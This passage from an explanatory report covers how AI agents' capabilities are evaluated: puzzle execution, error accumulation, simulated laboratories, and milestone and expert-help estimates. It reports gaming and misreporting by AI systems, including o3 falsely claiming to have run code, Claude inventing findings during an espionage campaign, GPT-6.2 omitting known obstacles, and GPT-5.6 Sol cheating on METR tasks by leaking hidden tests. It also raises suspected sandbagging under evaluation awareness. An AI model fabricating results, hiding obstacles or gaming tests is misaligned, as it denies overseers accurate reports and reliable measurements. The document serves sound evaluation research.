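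But the study has no human control group. As evidence that the tasks were not too hard, the researchers point to individual mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. This is convincing for the rhyme, but it does not show how often people would fail the full set of tasks, including the game theory ones.

Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, tried to separate knowing a principle from applying it, using an economic problem in which two firms choose where to open and what to charge. In three of the questions, the model had to use market data to infer something hidden, such as a rival's costs from its prices. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each response identified the right principle and applied it correctly. Singh tried several styles of prompt, including one that told the model to state its principles, make predictions and then decide. Each row below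 covers 27 responses.

| Model and prompt | Right principle | Right application |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, plain question | 8 (29.6%) | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, three phases | 9 (33.3%) | 1 (3.7%) |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 10 (37.0%) | 5 (18.5%) |
| GPT-5-mini, three phases | 7 (25.9%) | 7 (25.9%) |

Across all five prompt styles, GPT-4.1-mini applied the principle correctly once in 135 attempts. With the three-phase prompt, GPT-5-mini made two more correct applications but identified the right principle in seven responses instead of ten. Singh concludes that this prompt fully closed the gap between identifying and applying the principle. However, the gap closed partly because identification fell, and the gain of two could easily be chance with 27 responses to three questions. The experiment tests whether a model can use a principle it has named, and using it here means working out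 a written answer, not taking real-world action.

### Long puzzles with the solution supplied

A model might fail because its plan was wrong or because it made a mistake while following a good plan. One way to find out which is to give it a good plan. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) did this with puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

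One model was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. Models began to fail at around eight disks, which take 255. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt so that the models only had to follow it, but performance collapsed at roughly the same point. Checker Jumping, another puzzle, gave the same result. They concluded that the models had limited ability to follow logical steps. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) adds that models also wrote less once a puzzle was too hard for them, which Shojaee and colleagues had taken as a sign of reduced effort.

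In response, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the models failed because the test required them to write out every move. The full solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves. Even at five tokens a move (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), that is more than 160,000 tokens, which is more than these models could produce in one answer. Stopping early for this reason does not show that a model cannot solve the puzzle. The objection holds for 15 disks but does not explain the failures at eight, where the solution has only 255 moves.

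Some of the larger River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be together, also had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three, so it was a mistake to score a model's answer to these puzzles as a failure. But the model that managed 31 moves of the Tower of Hanoi also failed the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 moves. The *Comment* has a better explanation for this failure, which is that length is a poor measure of difficulty. Every move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while River Crossing requires a search among possible moves, so the model may well have failed at planning.

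### How small errors add up

Following a plan for hundreds of steps is hard even if every step is easy. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, makes errors independently, and never corrects them. Its chance of getting n steps right is pⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to some level s. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives n = ln s / ln p.

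| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

A short test would barely distinguish the last three rows, and a written explanation of the method could be perfect in all three. The formula also helps explain the Hanoi results. A model with 99.8% accuracy per move would solve puzzles with five disks 94% of the time, eight disks 60% and ten disks 13%, with no change in its ability to reason.

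Sinha and colleagues designed a task that measures execution on its own, because it needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total is 12 after the first turn and 7 after the second. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3 32B, fell below a 50% success rate on the whole sequence within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

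The accuracy was not constant. The researchers tested whether early mistakes caused later ones by rewriting the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's previous totals were wrong. They scored each new turn on whether the model added correctly to the previous total, right or wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models added almost perfectly after an error-free history, but they too got worse after one full of errors. People usually get better at a repetitive task with practice, but Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue a record of mistakes with more mistakes.

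The formula can also underestimate the chance of success, because many real mistakes are reversible. If a model with 99% accuracy per step notices and repairs 90% of its errors, its effective accuracy is 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Whether errors can be repaired depends on the task. An agent moving the shop's website can copy a missing file again, but it cannot restore an order that it deleted without a backup.

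### Lost state, habit and the use of code

Some failures begin when the model loses track of the situation. *BeyondBench* (2025) contains a transcript of a small model, Qwen3 4B, solving the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. It plays correctly up to move 22, then puts disk 5 on a peg that already holds the smaller disk 3. It makes invalid moves for another 40 steps and announces at move 63 that all the disks have arrived, though the shortest solution takes 127 moves. The model could state the rules and apply them for a while, but it lost track of where the disks were, an error that a grader would have missed by reading only the opening and the final claim.

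Habit can also override reasoning. When Schmied and colleagues filled the record of a button game with repeated presses of one button, Gemma2 2B then chose that button up to 96% of the time, even though another had given higher rewards. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time, but it tended to return to the best button it had already tried. Neither error came from a mistake in a long calculation, and the larger model made the familiar choice even when it had the right values.

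A model can avoid slips and losing track of the disks by writing a program for a computer to run. The *Comment* describes preliminary tests in which four models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, had to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, and each answer took fewer than 5,000 tokens. The model has to get only a few lines of code right, and the computer then keeps track of the disks and makes all 32,767 moves without error. The program is a textbook exercise that a model may have memorized, but that matters little if the aim is to find out whether an agent can solve the puzzle. A model that fails when it must list the moves can succeed when it may use a computer, so a claim about its capability has to specify the tools.

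Code helps less when the error comes from habit. Gemma2 could still have pressed green if it had used a program only to calculate the buttons' values. The program would have had to choose the button too. Sinha and colleagues also point out that much reasoning is too vague to turn into a program, and that a model has to be reliable to call the right tools in the right order. A beginner cannot use a program to check whether a cell culture looks unhealthy, for example, unless someone has already turned that judgement into something a computer can measure.

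### Which gaps have narrowed

Progress is clearest in reducing errors over many steps. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not make more mistakes after earlier errors, even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% success. Without written reasoning, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 completed no more than six. With it, the limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If errors were independent, Gemini's figure would imply an accuracy of about 99.8% per step and GPT-5's about 99.99%, so a tiny difference per step would account for a limit 18 times as long. Adding numbers is much simpler than most real work, so doing it well is necessary for long tasks but far from sufficient.

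It is less clear whether reasoning models have become better at using what they can define. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example of a concept and later to judge that same example. On a scale of inconsistency where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 failed 39% of the time when it had to produce an example and 52% when it had to edit one, no better than the average of the seven models tested.

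A written procedure that helps a larger model can also be useless to a smaller one. *From Execution to Capability* (2026) compared a model's successful and failed attempts at scientific programming and turned them into general written procedures. With these procedures, Qwen3.6 27B solved five more problems in a set of 80, a gain of about 6 percentage points, but Qwen3.5 9B barely improved. The smaller model gained 11 points after training on finished programs that the larger one had written using the procedures. Much of this gain came from the training itself, since training on programs written without the procedures also helped. On 30 held-out problems, training on programs written with the procedures led to only one more correct solution than training on programs written without them.

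Training a model to follow its own plans has had modest results. A small model answering questions about a scientific paper may work out that the answer is in a different section and then repeat the same search anyway. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained such models to draft a plan and follow it. Compared with another training method, this improved accuracy by 0.5% for a 3B model and 1.7% for a 7B model. A score that also rewards taking fewer steps rose by 4.9% and 3.5%, so the main benefit was less wasted searching.

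The newest leading models in these experiments date from 2025, and many of the largest gaps come from models that were small or already old. The leading models of late 2026 may no longer lose count after 15 additions, but the improvements on sums don't show that those models now act on everything they can explain.

### Performing a task without explaining it

A model can also perform a task without explaining it first. Schmied and colleagues trained two versions of Gemma2 2B on examples of good play at the button game. One version saw only the choices, and the other also saw the calculations. Both played about as well as the rule. The version that saw only the choices could play without writing any reasoning, but nobody tested whether it could explain the rule.

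Mancoridis and colleagues give a clearer example. A Claude model wrote a question about two people at a family reunion. One person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other person's mother's grandfather. The model correctly answered that the two were third cousins, since the brothers' parents were great-great-grandparents of both. When the researchers showed the model this answer and asked whether it was right, the model said it was not.

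Singh's results may contain more such cases. With the three-phase prompt, GPT-5-mini got seven principles and seven applications right, yet Singh lists a gap of 14.8%, or four responses. These four most likely had the right principle and the wrong application. If so, another four must have had the right application without the right principle, because the two totals are equal.

This evidence is limited, and none of it involves a dangerous task. But it supports the earlier caution against ruling out a capability because a model fails a written test.

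## Simulated runs and who decides what happens in them

In the button game and the adding task, a program set the rewards or had the correct total, so a wrong answer always counted as wrong. This is harder to guarantee when an agent has to run a whole simulated laboratory or office, because every action the agent takes needs a reply, including unexpected ones. The reply can come from the tested model itself, a second model, a program with fixed rules, or a working replica. A successful run is much stronger evidence that the model can carry out the procedure with some of these than with others.

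### Four sources of consequences

Suppose an agent has to make yoghurt in a simulated kitchen. It heats the milk to 85°C and stirs in the live yoghurt without letting the milk cool. In a real kitchen, the heat would kill the bacteria and the milk would stay liquid. Whether the simulation reports this failure depends on what generates its replies to the agent.

| Source of the replies | What goes in | What comes out | Errors it can expose | Errors it hides |
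|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model | A task and a request to act it out | A story with both actions and results | Missing steps and contradictions | Anything the model wrongly believes |
| A second model | The setting, the events so far and the latest action | A written observation | Mistakes that the second model notices | Mistakes that look sensible or that both models would make |
| A program with fixed rules | An action in a set format | New values, such as a temperature | Every breach of a rule in the program | Anything the rules don't cover |
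| A working replica | The same commands as the real system takes | The system's own response | Faults in the copied parts, including unforeseen ones | Faults in whatever the builders left out |

A model that writes the results itself will probably report firm yoghurt in the morning, because if it had recognised that the milk was too hot, it would have let the milk cool. A run like this adds little to a written procedure, although it is longer and may look more convincing.

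A second model that simulates the results at least has a chance of catching the mistake. This method goes back to ToolEmu, a 2023 test system in which one language model simulates the tools that another tries to use. An evaluator can describe a kitchen or a bank in a few paragraphs and start testing the same day, and the second model can respond to actions that no programmer foresaw. But because it can't measure real milk, it may take the 85°C into account and report that the milk is still liquid, or it may overlook the temperature and report success. A stronger model will overlook it less often, but it may share the agent's errors if both learned from the same texts.

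A program with fixed rules treats every agent alike, which makes comparisons fair. It flags every run in which an agent overheats the bacteria, but only if the programmer included a rule that they die above 55°C. Like a rubric, fixed rules can also reject a method that works, which makes an agent look less capable than it is.

A replica of a computer network doesn't need a list of rules, because it runs the same software as the real network and fails for the same reasons. Biology has no close counterpart, because only a living culture behaves just like another living culture. An evaluator who wants that much realism has to run a real experiment, perhaps on a harmless stand-in. Computer replicas also have gaps. A copy of the shop's server may have no customers placing orders during the move, and no administrator who would notice odd activity.

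Many simulations could combine these sources. A program might track the milk's temperature while a language model describes how the milk looks and smells. An evaluator then has to know which source produced each important reply, because a single label for the whole run would hide its least reliable part.

### Results that nothing produced

A language model writes its text one token at a time. When it has real tools, the scaffold stops it after each command, runs the command, and inserts the actual result before the model continues. Without tools, nothing stops the model, and the likeliest text after a command is a plausible result. Asked to load the shop's orders onto the new server, a model could write this:

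```
$ wc -l orders.csv
1284 orders.csv
$ import-orders orders.csv
1283 orders imported, 0 errors
```

The model wrote all four lines. The first command counts the lines in a file, which may not exist, and the second stands for a program that loads the orders. The numbers are consistent, since one of the counted lines would be a header. A real run could have printed the same text, so a grader cannot tell from the text whether the commands ran. The grader needs evidence from outside the model, such as the scaffold's log of commands or the orders in the database.

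In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 produced false claims that it had run code, though it had no tool for doing so. One of these claims was that it had run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users challenged such claims, the model generated justifications for them, so asking a model whether it ran something is a poor check.

A model can still invent results when it has real tools. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude as an agent against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Claude did most of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained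 login details that did not work, and it presented public information as a discovery.

Claude took part in real intrusions, so its invented findings didn't show that it was unable to help break into systems. But its role in the intrusions was no reason to trust its other reports, and the attackers had to check what it told them. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An evaluator who reads only the agent's final report also needs to check its claims, but has no real target to check them against.

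It is often unclear whether a model's false report is an accident. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* notes that models occasionally write in their reasoning that they intend to lie, and then lie. More often, they make false statements so plainly self-serving that people would blame a human for them regardless of intent. Whether a false report was an honest mistake matters to developers, who can probably reduce such mistakes over time, but it matters less for scoring a test, since the grader should reject the false result either way.

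Developers now test for some of these behaviours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a broken search tool among its tests of whether the model deceives users. This is a sensible test because any findings the model attributes to a tool that returned nothing are invented. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. An omission can be harder to catch than an invented result because every sentence in the report may be true.

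### Reaching the score by another route

An agent can also produce a real result that defeats the purpose of the test. Suppose a program scores the website move by looking for a test order in the new database. An agent with access to the database could write the order into it directly and get full marks, even though customers still couldn't reach the shop.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code into its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

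METR reports its results as a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep working. A model might finish a task that takes a person ten hours in twenty minutes.

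To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. A simple form of such a curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where P(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The last column below uses this formula, with b set to 1 for illustration, to show what each of METR's estimates would imply for an eight-hour task.

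| How METR treats cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Implied success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 59% |
| Discards those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 90% |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range | Over 97% |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, but the implied success rates on an eight-hour task differ by less than a factor of two. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the tasks as taking people between a few minutes and an entire day. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than any of them, so the estimate depends on extending the curve past the tasks tested. A few disputed runs can then change the estimate by weeks.

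Each way of counting relies on a questionable assumption. Treating cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have completed those tasks honestly, while treating it as success accepts the shortcut as a solution. Discarding the runs seems more neutral and fits Harding and Sharadin's view that evaluators should set aside outputs that were not attempts at the task, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks and could bias the estimate upwards if Sol cheated mainly on tasks it found difficult.

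METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The scoring rule would have mattered a lot to anyone comparing models by this test alone. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

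OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication because the post drew on confidential information. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR believes that the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators could therefore clarify the instructions, close the loophole and run the task again, which seems better than arguing over how to count the old runs. On a dangerous task, they would also have to decide which shortcuts a real attacker could use. A hacker who finds a password in a shared folder has still broken in, even if the test's designers expected a more sophisticated attack. But reading the expected answer from the scoring program wouldn't help a real attacker, because a real company has no scoring program.

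### A simulated laboratory

OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 system card on 17 November 2026. One of the card's biological tests, by Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the description of the test. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms and design a two-stage assessment to check its initial findings. The work, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory, included operating instruments, handling samples, recovering from mistakes and interpreting data. Nobody steered the model once a run had started.

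A simulated run covers much more than a written plan does. A model can write a good protocol without remembering which sample it treated on which simulated day or deciding what to do when a result makes no sense. According to thezvi, Sequitur found large improvements. OpenAI calls the test exploratory and has not yet set even a rough threshold for a result that would indicate concerning uplift. As with the written tests, this makes it hard to know how to respond when a model scores well.

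The improvement is surprising given the card's other biological results. According to thezvi's summary, scores on OpenAI's high-level tests fell slightly, and SecureBio found both gains and losses. Two experts in pandemic science tried to get new ideas for biological threats from the model using minimal, open-ended prompts, and judged it weak at combining known concepts into creative or novel scenarios.

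Thezvi suspects that Astra held back, deliberately or not, because it sensed it was being tested. This is possible, since the card reports more signs of evaluation awareness than for GPT-6 Astra. But Sequitur's simulation was also a test, and this doesn't by itself explain why the model did not hold back there. It seems at least as likely that the model became better at managing a long workflow without learning much more biology or becoming more inventive. If so, Sequitur's result is better evidence of whether the model could run an experiment than another set of questions would be.

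How much a simulated run shows about a model's ability to carry out a procedure depends on the simulation. Sequitur assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility with several sources of support for the model. A good result there is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the model in a spare room. "Handle" also means something different in simulation. The model gives an instruction to move a sample, and the sample arrives unless the simulation includes some way for the transfer to go wrong. Similarly, the model can show that it recovers from mistakes only if the simulation registers them. If a tube has the wrong label and the simulation doesn't track labels, the run continues unaffected.

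Comparisons between models are less sensitive to such gaps. If a newer model completes more of the workflow than an older one in the same simulation, it has probably improved at something the simulation represents well, such as keeping track of samples. It may also have become better at guessing what the simulation would accept. Repeating some of the runs in a real laboratory would help separate these explanations.

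### Checking a simulation against real outcomes

A simulation is good evidence about a task if evaluators have compared its outcomes with real ones on the steps that matter. They can do this by carrying out the same actions in both settings. Overall agreement is a poor measure because most of it may come from easy cases.

Suppose an evaluator repeats 50 simulated attempts at yoghurt in a real kitchen, with these invented results:

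| Real outcome | Simulation reported success | Simulation reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| Yoghurt sets | 42 | 0 |
| Milk stays liquid | 4 | 4 |

The simulation is right in 46 of 50 cases, or 92%. But it catches only four of the eight failures, and a program that always reported success would have been right in 84% of cases. If all four missed failures involved milk that was too hot, the evaluator should not use the simulation to judge whether an agent can control temperature. It might still be good enough for judging whether the agent can follow a timetable.

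The agreement between simulation and reality can also get worse when a new agent uses the simulation. An agent that tries many methods and keeps whichever one passes will tend to find methods that the simulation wrongly accepts. It can do this without intending to cheat, since it has no other way to tell a good method from a bad one. Evaluators need to repeat some of the new agent's simulated successes in reality, because a comparison based only on ordinary recipes would not reveal a loophole that nobody had used before.

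Some projects avoid this problem by using a program only for questions it can answer reliably. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to improve cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. Programmed checks rejected experiments that read well but that the robots could not run. Over six rounds, the laboratory ran the remaining experiments and returned the results to GPT-5, which used them to plan the next batch. The information about how well a design worked therefore came from real experiments, while the program checked only whether the robots could run it.

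Evaluators cannot compare simulated and real results for a dangerous task, but they can do so for a harmless stand-in and then argue that the simulation is about as accurate for the dangerous version. This argument is stronger for steps the two tasks share, such as keeping samples at the right temperature, than for steps that depend on the particular organism.

Researchers could also run a small number of careful experiments with people, record where the participants get stuck, and build those difficulties into a simulation that is cheap to repeat. The simulation would then represent human errors more realistically, but agents also make errors of their own. A simulation based on beginners who spilled samples or misread instruments might be unable to detect that an agent had reported a measurement it never took.

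## Partial demonstrations and the chance of completing the whole task

A partial demonstration takes place on the real system, so it avoids the gaps in a simulation, but the evaluator still has to estimate how likely the agent is to finish the whole job alone. Evaluators usually measure success on each part and combine the results. The combined estimate depends on assumptions about how the parts fit together, and changing one assumption can move the estimated risk from 1% to 99%.

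### Dividing a task into milestones

Running an agent on the whole task many times and counting the successes works badly when success is rare. If an agent succeeds on average once in 400 attempts, there is a 78% chance that 100 runs will contain no success. The evaluator could then conclude only that the success rate is probably below 3 or 4%, but for a dangerous task, even 1 in 400 may be too high.

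Suppose the task has two milestones and the agent passes each one time in 20. In 100 complete runs, about 95 fail at the first milestone and provide no evidence about the second. The evaluator can instead run the agent 100 times on the first half and another 100 times from the halfway point. Each batch should contain about five successes. Multiplying the two success rates gives an estimate of about 1 in 400, with roughly a third of the random error of an estimate from 100 complete runs.

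Phuong and colleagues (2024), a team at Google DeepMind, used this method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. The clearest account of how it works comes from Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. The milestones have to come in a fixed order. At each one, the evaluator starts the agent in a prepared state, as though it had already completed everything before that point. Phuong and colleagues built these states from solutions written by people. The estimate for the whole task is

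P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁),

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of passing the second milestone from a state in which the first is complete.

The website move might have three milestones: the files are on the new server, the database works there, and visitors arrive at the new address. A technician prepares one server with the files in place and another with both the files and the database, so the agent can attempt the second and third milestones separately. If the agent passes the first milestone in 8 of 10 runs, the second in 5 of 10 and the third in 4 of 10, the estimated chance of completing the whole move is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%.

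*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that Phuong and colleagues also used ten runs per milestone. Ten failures don't prove that a success rate is zero, so the method starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and updates on the results. After s successes in n runs, the average estimate is (s + 1) / (n + 2), which gives 1/12 after ten failures. On one self-proliferation task, which tests skills a model would need to spread on its own, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. The average estimate for the whole task is then (1/12)⁴, or about 1 in 20,700. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700.

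These numbers are reassuring in large part because the calculation multiplies the estimates for each milestone. If the evaluators had divided the same task into eight milestones and the agent had failed ten times at each, the average estimate would have been about 1 in 430 million. The 40 extra failures provide some new evidence, but they lower the estimate by a factor of more than 20,000 only because the calculation treats every milestone as a separate obstacle.

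### Counting expert help

An agent that never passes a milestone might still be close to passing it. Phuong and colleagues therefore used a second method, which measures how much help the agent needs from an expert. At each step, the model drafts several possible next actions, and software sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. The expert picks the first draft that would make progress. Choosing draft number i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The first draft counts as 1 bit, the second as about 2.6 and the third as about 3.6.

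To turn the total into a chance of success without help, the method halves the probability once for every bit:

P(task) = 2^(−bits) = the product of 1 / (i(i + 1)) over all steps.

Suppose loading the shop's database takes three actions, and the expert picks the first draft for the first action, the third for the next and the second for the last. The expert's help adds up to about 7.2 bits, and the estimated chance of completing the whole task is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144, or about 0.7%.

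The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to one, so they can serve as a guess at how likely each draft is to be the right one. This guess can be too low, because the estimate halves when the expert picks the first draft, even if every draft on the list would work. Højmark and colleagues show why no better conversion from bits to probabilities can fix this. Each trivial step added to an easy task, such as printing a greeting on the screen, adds at least one bit but barely affects the agent's success. With enough of these steps, the easy task has as many bits as a hard one, but the agent still succeeds at it far more often, so no formula based on bits alone can give the right success rate for both.

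In the simplest test task, the agent had to submit the number 1, then keep doubling it and submitting the result. It succeeded in 96% of complete runs, but the expert-help method estimated its chance of success at 0.4%. The formula gives that estimate if the expert accepts the first draft eight times in a row.

The method can still help show whether a model ever produces the right action, including on tasks that don't divide neatly. It takes a lot of expert time, because the expert has to read the drafts at every step. The bits don't measure what a novice could do with the model, because a novice couldn't reliably pick the right draft.

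### Comparing the estimates with complete runs

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten harmless tasks that GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 could complete often enough that the success rate could be measured directly. They chose tasks in which each step depended on the one before. The tasks involved typing commands, running short programs and solving logic or maths problems. The researchers ran the agent 100 times on each whole task and 100 times at each milestone. For the expert-help method, they used three guided runs per task, with 16 drafts at every step.

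They graded the complete runs in two ways. Under strict grading, the agent had to submit the right answer at every milestone, in order, as well as the right final answer. Under the other rule only the final answer counted. These are six of the ten tasks:

| Task | Success, strict grading | Success, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Expert-help estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve puzzles to find the next file | 46% | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
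| Calculate quantities of a gas | 58% | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Analyse food sales | 73% | 95% | 77% | 5.5% |
| Work out who gave no gift | 38% | 48% | 32% | 1.7% |
| Write and use a number sequence | 72% | 76% | 67% | 14% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

The milestone estimates match the strict results well. The strict success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for only one task, which the agent completed once in 100 runs, so its real rate is uncertain anyway. When only the final answer counted, the milestone estimate was too low for all ten tasks, and the observed rate fell outside the interval for seven. Some of these gaps were small. For the number sequence, the interval ended at 75.3% and the observed rate was 76%, a difference too small to be meaningful with 100 runs. But the agent completed the file puzzles about twice as often as estimated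 from the milestones.

Højmark and colleagues attribute the gap to solutions that the milestones leave out. In 33 of the 100 runs on the file puzzles, the agent got the right final answer without submitting a correct answer at every milestone. It may have skipped a puzzle, guessed, or failed to report an intermediate answer properly. An agent moving the shop's website could likewise copy the old server's entire disk and never export the database. A test that starts with an exported file would not reveal this route. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to get worse on complex tasks, which have more solutions that no one planned for.

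More runs would not help, because the error is a bias. For N runs, the variance of the direct estimate is p(1 − p) / N, where p is the chance of completing the whole task. With N runs at each milestone, the variance of the product is approximately

p² × the sum of (1 − pᵢ) / (N pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the chance of passing milestone i. Højmark and colleagues prove that this is never larger than the variance of the direct estimate. Their formula leaves out some small terms, but the result also holds with those terms included. With enough runs, an evaluator would get a very precise estimate of about 39% for the file puzzles, and the agent would still solve them 79% of the time.

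### Clean starting points

The good match under strict grading may be partly due to how Højmark and colleagues chose their starting points. They started each later milestone from a randomly selected state that the agent itself had reached, including any mess it had left. An agent that starts from a person's solution has a cleaner starting point, and its success from there may not reliably predict how it would do after its own earlier work.

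Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose measuring this difference. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of making each of four repairs to a program when it starts from a correct version every time. Multiplication predicts that it will complete all four 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. If it completes them in only 10% of unbroken runs, ordinary accumulation of errors cannot explain the whole decline. They define the horizon residual as

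Γ = ln(predicted success / observed success),

which here is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.41. A positive value means that the agent does worse in unbroken runs than its separate results predict, and a negative value means that it does better, perhaps because it recovers from mistakes.

Software tests suggest that agents can do much worse on continuous work than on the same kind of work attempted in separate parts. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a set of 100 chains of bugs in which later repairs build on earlier ones. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to continue from their own changes. Nearly half of the later failures (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code. In another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, agents scored around 80% or more on milestones attempted separately, while the best score for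 continuous work was 38%. The ChainSWE comparison is stronger evidence because it uses the same bugs in both conditions.

A milestone estimate can be too low because it misses other ways to complete the task, or too high because the prepared starting states are cleaner than those the agent would reach on its own. These errors won't necessarily cancel out. Prepared states can also be harder for the agent, which may struggle to understand files that someone else has arranged in an unfamiliar way.

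### What a failed attempt erases

These estimates are all for a single try at the task, but someone who wants to do harm can try again. How much that helps depends on what they lose when an attempt fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyse this with a simple model in which an agent must reach k milestones in order, and each attempt is at one milestone. A success moves the agent forward. A failure may send it back to the start or to the last saved point, or leave it where it is.

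Suppose there are four milestones, the agent has a 10% chance of passing each, and it has 100 attempts. If every failure sends it back to the start, it can finish only by passing all four milestones in a row. A run of four successes can end at any attempt from the 4th to the 100th, which gives 97 possibilities, each with a probability of at most 0.1⁴. The chance of finishing is therefore at most

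(B − k + 1) × p₁p₂…pₖ = 97 × 0.1⁴ = 0.97%,

where B is the number of attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes anywhere in the 100 attempts. It should get about ten, and the binomial distribution puts its chance of getting at least four at 99.2%.

| What a failure erases | Chance of finishing within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Everything | At most 1% |
| Everything since the halfway point | About 23% |
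| Nothing | About 99% |

The middle row shows the same model's result for an agent that saves its progress after the second milestone. Saving once makes the agent more than 20 times as likely to finish, even though its skill at each milestone is unchanged.

Extra attempts also increase the risk more when failures don't erase progress. Suppose a model makes B attempts, each with probability p of reaching the next of k milestones. As long as the risk that it completes the whole task is small, that risk is roughly Bpᵏ if every failure erases all progress and (Bp)ᵏ / k! if failures erase none. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the first risk but multiplies the second by 16.

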